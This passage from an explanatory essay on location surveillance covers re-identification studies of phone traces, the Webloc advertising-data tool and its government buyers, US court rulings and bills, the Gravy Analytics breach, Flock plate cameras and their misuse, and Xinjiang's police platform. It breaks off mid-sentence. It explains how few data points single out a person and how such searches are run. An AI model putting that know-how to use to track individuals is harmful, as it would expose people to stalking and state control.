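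Home and workplace together are far more revealing than either alone. Suppose that 60 adults live in Novak's block of flats and 300 people work for her employer, in a city with 500,000 adults. If neighbours chose their jobs independently, the expected number of other residents who worked there would be 59 × 300 / 500,000, or about 0.04. An analyst who compared a list of residents with a list of staff would almost certainly find only her name on both. Neighbours often work in the same places, but even if the expected overlap were ten times as large, there would be about a 70% chance that she was the only match.

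Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used US census data to measure how many people share the same pair of home and work locations. When both locations were known to the census block, typically a city block, the median worker was the only person with their pair. When both were known only to the census tract, an area with a few thousand residents, the median worker was one of 21 people with the same pair.

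Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to investigate thefts that included thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. They searched for phones that had been near several of the scenes, and the same identifiers appeared at one apartment after each crime. The police also found the bar where the suspect worked and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend.

### How few points single someone out

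An analyst can also start from a person and look for their trail. If the police know four times and places at which Novak spoke in public, they can search for a phone that was at all four. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how often such a search would leave a single candidate, using fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each call or text added a point to a person's trail, made up of the hour and the mast. For 95% of people, four points picked at random from their trail appeared together in no one else's, and two points were enough to single out more than half.

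Making the data coarser only slightly reduced the share of unique trails. That share fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would cut it by about a fifth (10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.79).

The study measured whether each trail was unique, which does not by itself reveal a person's name. Its test points came from the same records as the trails, so they always matched. If police used four dates from a newspaper, some phones would have no record at those hours, especially in advertising data, where a phone appears only when an app sends its position.

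Another objection was that more trails would coincide in a population larger than 1.5 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The Risk of Re-identification Remains High Even in Country-Scale Location Datasets*. Using three months of location data and a statistical model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. That estimate depends on the model. The lower bound they could prove was 22% with four points and 87% with five.

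People's movements are also repetitive. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, took three months of records for 50,000 people, whom they selected from about ten million because they used their phones often. For each person they calculated the entropy of the sequence of masts, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. A typical value was 0.8 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice between 1.7 equally likely places. A result from information theory called Fano's inequality converts the entropy *S* into an upper limit Π on how often any method could predict the next location correctly, where *N* is the number of places the person visits:

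*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (*N* − 1)

With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 70, Π is about 0.93. The average limit in the study was also 93%, and nobody's was below 80%.

This is the best that any method could do for frequent phone users located to the nearest phone mast. Much of the predictability comes from routine, since most people are at home at three in the morning. A secret meeting departs from routine, so it would probably be among the 7% of cases that even a perfect method would get wrong. Predictability is more useful for the fourth task, acting on the result, because the police can use it to decide where to wait. ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, has said that the agency wants commercial data that will take its agents to "targets with high fidelity and confidence", according to MeriTalk's *ICE Explores Big Data, Ad-Tech Tools to Power Investigations*.

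### What US agencies have bought

ICE is the best-known American customer for Webloc. It agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for a year of Webloc and Tangles, Penlink's tool for searching social media, starting in September 2025. It was still paying for Webloc data in October 2026, according to *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026). If the data still cover the 500 million devices the reseller claimed in 2021, the contract costs less than half a cent per device per year, far below even Sprint's $30 a month for one phone.

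| Buyer | Purchase | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | Webloc and Tangles, up to $2.3 million, September 2025 to September 2026 | Investigations of cross-border crime, according to a contract document |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Webloc licences; the bureau cancelled the contract in 2026 | 341 searches, 222 of them for active cases |
| Dallas police | Webloc in 2025, under a three-year agreement worth $303,963 | Little, according to the department |
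| Elk Grove police, California | Webloc and Tangles, five-year contract from 2023 | Leads on sex trafficking and organised shoplifting |

The details for all the buyers except the ATF come from Citizen Lab, and the ATF's figures come from Biometric Update's *ATF drops AdTech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data*. Customs and Border Protection has also bought advertising data to follow people's movements, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*. The full extent of the purchases is unknown. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make law enforcement disclose its purchases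 too.

Webloc's operators can draw a boundary on a map, list every phone inside it during a chosen period, and follow those phones to homes and workplaces. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* describes monitoring a whole neighbourhood this way. Operators can also enter a known advertising ID to see up to three years of its history, or ask for an alert when a new phone enters an area. Another function finds phones that have visited the same places, which helps to show who knows whom.

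Operators can also search for phones that were at each of two or more chosen places. Roy Boyd, the sheriff of Goliad County, Texas, told the *Texas Observer* how an analyst used such a search to look for a suspected people smuggler. Officers could not identify the driver from the licence plate, but they had found a shop receipt. Six phones had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. Boyd did not say whether this led to an arrest.

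The data take between four and 24 hours to arrive, according to the sales documents, so Webloc cannot replace a team of officers following someone by car. Unlike the officers, it can search past locations. Months after a rally, an analyst can find out who was there, even if the analyst had no interest in the rally at the time.

Agencies and vendors defend the purchases on three grounds. The Los Angeles police said they used "commercially available anonymized data". Penlink says phone users consented, and that its customers use the tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Anonymity is the weakest of these defences, since the sales documents explain how to find the person behind each ID. People do consent in a limited sense when they tap "allow" on a weather app's request for their location, but few would expect the data to reach the police.

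Agencies have used the tools for more than their stated purposes. Tucson bought its licences for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a border security fund, then used them to investigate the cigarette thefts and to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Of the documented American uses, protest monitoring comes closest to control as defined here, though nothing suggests that the Tucson police tried to break up an organisation.

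Foreign buyers face fewer checks. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, and the government bought new licences in March 2026, a few weeks before a national election. People familiar with Hungary's intelligence agencies told VSquare, an investigative news site, that they feared the tools could be used to monitor journalists and the opposition, because no judge oversees intelligence collection there.

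The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, concluded in 2023 that several of the department's agencies had broken federal law in how they bought phone location data. The agencies had often failed to complete the required privacy reviews, according to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*. ICE said it stopped using such data late that year. In January 2026 it asked companies what location data and analysis they could supply, and in March, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into its purchases. In October ICE announced plans to buy a Penlink system, with an AI assistant, for searching billions of wiretap, phone and location records. Its notice does not specify whether the system will include Webloc data.

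### Why agencies can buy what they need a warrant to demand

For decades, under what is called the third-party doctrine, the Supreme Court treated information that people had given to a business as outside the Fourth Amendment, so the police needed no warrant for bank records or a list of dialled numbers. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of phone mast records, containing 12,898 locations, for a man they suspected of taking part in several robberies. The court ruled five to four that this was a search and normally required a warrant. The majority reasoned that the records were unusually revealing and that people cannot avoid producing them if they carry a phone.

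Agencies have read *Carpenter* as a rule about what the government may compel. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant for data it bought. On this view, a purchase compels nobody, and the police are only buying what any advertiser could buy. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also leaves a gap. It stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but it lets them give many of those records to other businesses, which can sell them on. The Act mostly does not cover data brokers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) calls this a loophole that lets agencies buy what they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

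In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares government purchases of location data to a police officer paying a landlord to let him into a tenant's flat. The tenant would have a weaker complaint if the lease allowed the landlord to admit paying visitors, and data brokers argue that phone users signed something similar. Critics could reply that almost nobody knew what they were agreeing to. The buyer also matters, because an advertiser who learns where someone sleeps cannot arrest them.

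The Supreme Court returned to phone location in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Police with no suspect in a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant directing Google to search its users' location histories for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building during a period of about an hour. According to Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*, Google first supplied locations without names, the police narrowed the list and asked for more information about some of the phones, and Google then identified the remaining account holders. Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, reports that the first list covered 19 users and the last named three, including Okello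 Chatrie. Google received its first geofence request in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining the location data was a search, even for a short period and even though Google held the records. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. The sixth, Justice Gorsuch, reached the same result because he considered the location history to be Chatrie's own property (Reason, *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates*, 2026). Justice Alito, who had worried about cheap surveillance in *Jones*, dissented and called the decision an "irresponsible escapade". He wrote that it would make no difference to Chatrie's case, since the police had a warrant. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether that warrant was specific enough (Fritze, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, 2026).

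*Chatrie* did not settle whether agencies can buy location data. A Webloc search of an area works much like a geofence warrant, but Kagan wrote that the police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", and a buyer makes no demand. The argument that users gave up their privacy by sharing data with a technology company is now much weaker, so a defence of purchases must rely mainly on the seller's willingness. Gorsuch's reasoning could extend to purchases, since a broker has no right to sell someone else's property. But no other justice joined him, and Google's location history was a personal record in the user's own account, unlike an ad auction request.

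Members of both parties in Congress first introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location records without a court order. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 to 199, but it stalled in the Senate, according to CPPA's *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026), a presentation to California's privacy regulator. Montana passed its own version in 2025.

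Two bills from March 2026 would also restrict federal purchases. The House bill went to committee on 5 March, according to BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026). A week later, Wyden and three other sponsors introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, according to *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026) from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. Both bills would also reform Section 702, the law that allows American intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Supporters hoped that the need to renew Section 702 would lead Congress to pass the restrictions. But the law lapsed in June, and existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November 2026 the purchases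 were still legal, and 80 civil rights groups were asking Democratic leaders to end them in the Congress that meets in January.

### Gaps in the data

Advertising data cover only some phones for some of the time. A phone has to run an app that shares its location, and both Apple and Google have made such sharing harder. iPhone apps must ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps, and if the user refuses, the app receives a row of zeros in place of the advertising ID. Precise location requires a separate permission. Brokers therefore concentrate on apps that need precise location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. For other phones, they often guess the location from the internet address, which may identify only the city.

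Location data that covers only some phones is more likely to reveal a group than a particular person. Suppose that each phone at a meeting has an independent 20% chance of appearing in the data. An analyst looking for Novak would miss her 80% of the time, and would see both her and a particular friend only 4% of the time. But if ten people attended, the chance that at least one of their phones appeared would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The police might then trace that phone to its owner, whom they could force to talk. Opponents would therefore all have to be careful, because one member whose weather app shares location data could expose the rest.

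Many of the recorded locations are also wrong. Citizen Lab argues that this does not matter for targeted surveillance, even if 90% of the data are flawed, as long as the data include the target's identifier. This is plausible when an analyst already has a suspect and can check the location trail against other evidence. It is less convincing when an analyst searches by place, because a wrong coordinate can make it look as if an uninvolved person was at the scene.

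There is little evidence that the tools work well. The ATF called its use of Webloc a limited pilot and said the tool did not meet its needs, although it cancelled the contract only after questions from Congress. One analyst in Pinal County, Arizona, reported using the tool only a few times. The *Texas Observer* contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that either the technology was a waste of money or the police were hiding it from the courts.

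### The Gravy Analytics breach

In January 2025 an intruder stole location records from Gravy Analytics, an American broker whose subsidiary Venntel had sold data to US agencies, including ICE. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that the intruder had used a stolen access key to copy files from its cloud storage. In December 2024 the FTC had accused Gravy and Venntel of selling sensitive location data without making sure that people had consented. Gravy claimed to collect more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, according to the FTC's complaint.

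The intruder posted a sample of the data on a Russian-language forum. Baptiste Robert, who runs the French security company Predicta Lab, found more than 30 million location points in it. Some came from phones at the White House, the Kremlin and the Vatican, and he could follow one person from New York to a home in Tennessee. Cox (2025) reported in *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* that the stolen files listed thousands of apps. Several of the app makers said they had no relationship with Gravy, as one would expect if the data came from advertising auctions.

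The breach is stronger evidence for the transfer claim than the government purchases are, because the intruder needed neither a contract nor the owner's cooperation. Robert also compared the points with known Russian military sites and identified phones that probably belonged to soldiers, using a sample that anyone on the forum could download.

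## Licence plate cameras in the United States

American police can learn where someone has driven without advertising data, because thousands of towns have roadside cameras that photograph every passing car and read its plate. London's police first recorded plates this way in the 1970s, during the conflict with the Irish Republican Army, according to the technology policy scholar Jess Reia in FlaglerLive. American police often mounted early plate readers on patrol cars. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, now leads the market. It sells subscriptions to fixed, solar-powered cameras that a town can mount on a pole.

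### From a passing car to a search result

Suppose there is a Flock camera at the corner of Station Street. When Novak drove past it at 7:10 pm, this is what happened:

1. The camera took a still picture of her car.
2. Software read the plate, KLM 204, and recorded the type of vehicle. It also noted anything distinctive, such as a bumper sticker, a roof rack or a missing hubcap.
3. The system stored these details in an online database with the time and the camera's position.
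4. It compared the plate with lists of wanted vehicles. If the car had been on one, the local police would have received an alert at once.

An officer can later search the database by plate or by description. Typing in KLM 204 brings up every place where a camera recorded the car. Describing a car in ordinary words brings up all the cars that match, even without a plate or a suspect. The Stasi's card index allowed something like the plate search, but nothing like the search by description.

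After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, had no name or plate, only a tip about a grey Nissan from Florida. According to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), they searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The plate led them to a rental company, and within a week of the shooting they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

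The cameras record ordinary drivers just as often. CBS News' *Texas lawmakers propose banning or restricting Flock cameras* reports that when the station gave Dallas police the plate number of one of its own cars, they found 87 pictures of it from a single month. Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, which has 176 cameras, two residents who sued found that the system had logged one of them 526 times and the other 849 times between mid-February and early July, or roughly four and six times a day. The records have gaps where there are no cameras, but a driver who leaves her phone at home, as Novak did, still has to display a plate.

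### How small contracts add up to a national network

*San Diego’s AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, April 2026) put Flock's network at 80,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. In August the company claimed more than 120,000, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). The network probably did not grow by half in four months, since a single police search had already covered 83,000 cameras in May 2025. Volunteers have mapped about 110,000, and a private researcher lists as many as 175,000. The cameras make about 20 billion scans a month (Reason Foundation, *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*), or about two a day for every person in the country.

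Each police department chooses whether to share its records with nobody, selected partners, or departments across the country. De Boer reports in *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* that departments that publish details of their use have a median of 12 cameras and share data with a median of 217 other organisations. If those partners also had 12 cameras each and shared in return, a town that paid for 12 could search data from about 2,600 cameras. Officers from 217 organisations, nearly all of them answerable to voters elsewhere, could look up the town's residents.

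Between March and May 2026, 3,904 agencies ran nearly 3.9 million searches that covered North Carolina's licence plate records, and about 90% of the searches came from outside the state. Houston's police alone ran more than 306,000. Over 341,000 searches were logged as being about traffic infractions, a use that North Carolina forbids. These figures come from The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras*, which credits a local lawyer who obtained the search logs.

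Sheriffs, town councils, universities, hospitals and shops built this system through separate contracts, without a decision by any legislature or federal agency. Four years after Flock's founding, homeowners' associations still made up more than 40% of its business. In New Hanover County, North Carolina, the sheriff contracted for more than three dozen cameras, and several county commissioners later said they were unaware of the details. San Diego signed contracts for more than 3,000 smart streetlights and plate readers in 2016 and did not tell the public for three years. Reia adds that vendors offer free trials, which can bypass local oversight laws.

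The low price also made the decision easy. New Hanover's contract cost $219,000 for two years. That is about $3,000 a year for each camera, which would pay for about eleven hours of the five-car tail that Bankston and Soltani describe.

The cameras' capabilities can also change after a town has approved them. Abramsky reports that many contracts let the company update the software without asking the local authorities, so a council that voted for a device to find stolen cars may later own part of a system that reconstructs journeys. Sheriff's departments in Wisconsin, Colorado and Virginia ended their contracts in September 2026 after realising that the cameras recorded and shared more than the departments thought they had agreed to. The number of cameras is also hard to check, as departments' public web pages account for only 36% of those that volunteers have mapped.

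### Immigration, abortion and protest

Federal agents have obtained plate records through local police, including in states that prohibit such sharing. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in 2025, but an agent without an account can ask a willing local officer to run the search. The log then shows the local department's name. Blocking federal accounts does not prevent this, because the local officer is an authorised user.

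In October 2025 researchers at the University of Washington reported that the Border Patrol had access to the licence plate camera networks of at least ten police departments in the state, none of which had authorised it. Police analysts suggested that individual officers had probably passed the information on. The same month California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data out of state, after a local broadcaster counted at least 550 immigration-related searches of the city's records in nine months. A 2025 audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that ICE agents had received Flock data in violation of state law.

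In May 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who it said had self-administered an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. Sheriff Adam King said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). If he is right, the search may have been justified, but it showed that one county could look for a woman across most of the country without asking a judge.

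The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against the cameras, found in 2025 that police around the country had used Flock's database to track protesters. A camera near a rally records the plates of people who drive there, and a search of records from the following weeks would show where those cars usually park. As with Tucson's phone searches, there is no sign that police tried to break up an organisation, though the technology would allow it.

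Police can also treat legal travel as grounds for suspicion. In April 2025 deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, where marijuana is illegal, noted that a man often drove to Michigan, where it is legal. They cited those trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching his car.

### Officers who search for their own reasons

Officers have also used the cameras to follow people they know. The *Washington Post* found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misuse, many for tracking current or former partners. A police chief in Georgia looked up his ex-girlfriend about 600 times. Police in Florida arrested an officer in August 2026 over more than 700 searches for his estranged wife's car in under two years.

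Police staff misused databases before Flock existed. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which officers or other staff lost their jobs or were suspended for misusing confidential records. Most older databases could supply an address or a criminal record, while a plate network can show a violent man where his wife has been driving since she left him.

Audits depend on honest entries and honest auditors. In City Journal, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, describe a Missouri city where officers explained 85% of searches with a single word. They also describe a Milwaukee detective who investigated a colleague's misuse while allegedly running 20 improper searches himself. He logged each one as "test" or "training".

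The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, has documented at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped, sometimes at gunpoint, or jailed because of errors involving plate readers. The cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases. In most of the others, an officer entered the wrong information or misunderstood the result. A 23-year-old shop worker in Florida spent 13 days in jail in October 2025 after the system wrongly linked her to a fatal crash, although her car had no collision damage.

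### Cameras open to the internet

Flock also sells a video camera called the Condor, which uses AI to detect people and follow their movements. Two security researchers, Jon Gaines and Benn Jordan, used a commercial search engine to find at least 60 of them open to the internet, according to WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*. Anyone who found one could watch live video, download a month of recordings and change its settings without a password. The picture was sharp enough to show what pedestrians were wearing.

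Hackers who broke into a Flock plate reader told *Wired* in September 2026 that it detects drivers as well as cars. Senator Josh Hawley said the same month that the cameras can photograph people inside their vehicles and that the company's database can be searched with a picture of a person. Flock says its plate readers track vehicles, not people. The cameras could photograph drivers without tracking them, since a photograph does not identify anyone until software compares it with another. Flock could add that comparison by changing its software, without replacing the cameras.

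### What Flock denies and what it has changed

Josh Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, told Abramsky that the company has never worked with ICE, has no back door in its system, and does not share or sell data, which he said belong entirely to its customers. The documented cases are consistent with these denials, because a federal agent who borrows a local officer's account does not need a contract or a back door.

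The claim about ownership is weaker. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general published an audit of the department's contracts with Flock. One let the company keep data for five years, and another let it use material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". The department has since drafted terms that would forbid vendors from training AI on its data.

Flock has disabled sharing with federal agencies in states that prohibit it, and it sells a tool that alerts supervisors to suspicious searches. One Georgia department fired five officers after using it. In August 2026 the company cut its recommended storage period from 30 days to seven, though customers can choose a longer one, and added a function that lets detectives keep particular records for longer. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that more than 90% of searches without a full plate happen within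 a week. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, which are the ones that trace a known person. A week may also be long enough to learn someone's routine, since the Norfolk driver recorded four times a day would appear nearly 30 times.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Flock Safety claims on its website that police use its products to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the cameras helped police clear 134 cases and recover 87 stolen vehicles in 2025, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Neither source shows how many of those cases the police would have solved anyway.

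The best evidence on whether licence plate cameras reduce crime is a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams. They compared crime at 216 police agencies, before and after each switched on its first camera, with crime at agencies of similar size without cameras. In the first year, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the agencies without cameras. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general improvement in policing a less likely explanation.

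| Outcome | Estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down about 11% in the first year | Agencies chose when to install cameras, often during a wider push against car theft |
| Vehicle thefts solved | Up about 16% | The rise began before the cameras were switched on |
| Share of stolen cars recovered | No detectable change | A stolen car must pass a camera, and an officer must be free to respond |
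| Time to recovery, for recovered cars | About six hours shorter | A small gain |

The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Flock Safety supplied the installation dates but says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the findings. The size of the comparison group is uncertain, since Mourtgos and Adams put it at 1,800 agencies in their article and Reason Foundation puts it at 3,108. Agencies may also have bought cameras when thefts were unusually high, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

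American police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% increase in solved thefts would raise that share to only about 9.5%.

Earlier studies found less benefit. A randomised trial published in 2011 sent patrol cars with plate readers to some of 30 crime hot spots but not others, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, calls such patrols ineffective. The readers moved with the patrol cars, so the trial is weak evidence about cameras that watch a road all day. A study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, found improvements, but they could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. Thefts and shootings fell in Atlantic City after it expanded its camera network, but the city started another crime programme the same month.

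These results may understate how well the cameras would work against ordinary people. A car thief can change the plates or abandon the car within hours, whereas a political organiser drives her own car, with her own plates, to the same places every week.

### Cities and states pull back

Cities ended 82 Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that 149 cities and counties cancelled or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and August 2026, more than half of them in August. In September, New Hanover's commissioners voted 4–0 to leave their contract nine months early. The Post Millennial's *Midterm voters reject Flock surveillance cameras amid privacy concerns* reports that in November voters in York, Maine, banned plate readers and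 a majority in League City, Texas, opposed keeping theirs. Not every cancellation was about privacy; Oberlin, Ohio, left because the price went up. Langley says that Flock is gaining customers ten times as fast as it is losing them.

Local votes are a weak way to reduce the network, even when they go against it, because joining benefits a town more than leaving protects its residents. A town that leaves can no longer search other towns' cameras, but its residents are still photographed when they drive to the next county or park at a hardware shop. Other departments may also hold copies of records they have already retrieved.

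States can do more. Florida barred local police from placing the cameras on state highways around the start of September 2026. At about the same time, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped the use of state money for them, which affected nearly half of the Dallas police's more than 600 cameras. Twenty-seven states have laws on plate readers, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. Virginia requires routine records to be deleted after 21 days and Nebraska after 180 days, while California forbids sharing records with any agency outside the state. The El Cajon lawsuit shows that a police department can ignore such a ban for months.

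### Courts disagree about warrants

Judges have disagreed about whether *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* apply to licence plate searches. In Tulsa County, Oklahoma, a deputy looked up a rental car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received more than 50 records from several states covering 30 days. He then stopped the driver for following another car too closely, which led to the discovery of a large quantity of methamphetamine. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that obtaining a month of someone's movements was a search that violated the Fourth Amendment, and she excluded the evidence. She also found that the deputy had held the driver for too long, as Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* explains, so a higher court could uphold the result without deciding whether the plate search was constitutional. Flock expects the ruling to be overturned.

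An Ohio county judge reached the opposite conclusion a week later. In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, also declined to follow Hill. He wrote that cameras that a driver has to pass provide only a "snapshot" of where a car was, and that courts may not speculate about what Flock's system could become. Like Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule, this approach can miss gradual change, because each new camera or software update alters the network only slightly.

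A case in Boulder, Colorado, goes further than Hill's. On 18 November Judge Michael Kotlarczyk allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that the city's cameras conduct a search when they collect the records, even if no officer ever looks at them. *Colorado Judge* (Macon, 2026) reports that the city's police chief argued that a private company takes the pictures. The judge replied that the city had hired it to do so. He decided only that the claim is plausible, and he relied on Colorado's constitution, which gives more protection than the Fourth Amendment.

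Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the cameras and asks how many a police force must have before it needs a warrant. Any number would be arbitrary. The Institute for Justice has drafted a model law that sets a time limit instead, requiring a warrant for records of a car's movements more than 24 hours old, with exceptions for stolen cars and emergencies. Under such a law, a judge would probably have readily let the Providence police look for the grey Nissan but refused the Tulsa deputy, who had only a California plate to go on.

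## China: Xinjiang's police platform and the national camera network

China's Ministry of Public Security planned a linked national surveillance system from the start, whereas American towns built their plate-reader network one contract at a time. China also has no independent courts in which to challenge the system, while American judges are still deciding who may search theirs. The Chinese system is most extensive in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Since late 2016 the authorities there have detained large numbers of them, including, by credible estimates, as many as a million people in "political education" camps.

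Police in Xinjiang use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers records about residents and sends officers the names of people it flags. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes what the app contained. The investigators had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could read the app's forms, menus and code but had to infer what the central system did with the data officers entered.

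### What the platform records

The app prompts officials to enter a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, car, bank accounts and relatives. They file all of it under the person's national identity card number. The platform also receives data automatically from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones, and it draws on electricity use and apparently on parcel deliveries. Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read each car's plate and made the driver swipe an identity card before filling up. Some checkpoints also have "data doors", which collect identifiers from the phones of people who think they are only showing a card.

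A Webloc analyst has to work out who owns an advertising ID, but police in Xinjiang can mostly skip that step because they start from a named person's identity card number and the law requires people to register phones and cars in their own names. The authorities have also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and can link these to the same number.

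Electricity and parcel records are kept for billing and delivery, so the platform's use of them is some evidence for the transfer claim. It is weaker evidence than the Gravy breach, because these records moved between organisations that all answered to the same party.

### What raises a flag, and what officers do next

The platform sends officers what the app calls investigative missions. An officer receives a name and a reason, visits the person or their relatives, fills in a form, and states whether the police should look further. The forms show what the authorities wanted explained:

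| Reason for the alert | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether the resident bought appliances, is renovating, farms, or owns tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| The person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner | Why somebody else was driving |
| A phone, identity card or vehicle has gone "off-grid" | For a car, whether the owner sold it, lent it or left Xinjiang with it; for a card, whether the holder is in hospital, at school or in detention |
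| Someone has stayed abroad "for too long" | Where they went, why, whom they know there, and what is on their phone |
| A relative has started a new phone account | Why the relative wanted the number |

Few of the things the app flagged were crimes. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Viber, along with behaviour such as "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". It had a separate category for people related to someone who had left the country three days earlier. Some rules, such as those on unauthorised preaching, were specifically about religion, but most would have applied to anybody.

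A former resident, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, described what happened to her family after an alert. An official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said 11 years, he told her she was lying and that it was seven. Her mother was frightened and accidentally ended the call. She then bought a new SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call Aylin, who lived abroad. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son over the card.

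The platform's documented flags needed only linked records and a list of rules, not AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform mostly applied simple rules, such as sending an officer whenever a car's driver was not its owner, and that it was probably less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. The platform's app contained login code from Face++, a Chinese facial recognition company, but the code did not function. Sania and colleagues nevertheless include the platform among their six AI systems, which they limited to those with credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics. Both assessments could be right, because the central system may do more than the app reveals, and some of the cameras that feed it recognise faces.

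The platform could also restrict people without any officer deciding to. Alim, another former resident, spent several weeks in detention for "disturbing social order". A week after his release, he set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping centre, and the police who came advised him to stay at home. The authorities barred some people from leaving China, some from leaving their home district, and others from entering public places. Under Mao, the police had kept nearly everyone where they were registered. These graded limits let the authorities bring back that control for selected people while other workers moved freely to where employers wanted them.

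### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents from Xinjiang's security authorities. Some were bulletins to local officials about people the platform had identified. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

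*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) also reports what happened to the people on the lists. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 people it called suspicious. After officials had checked them, the results were as follows:

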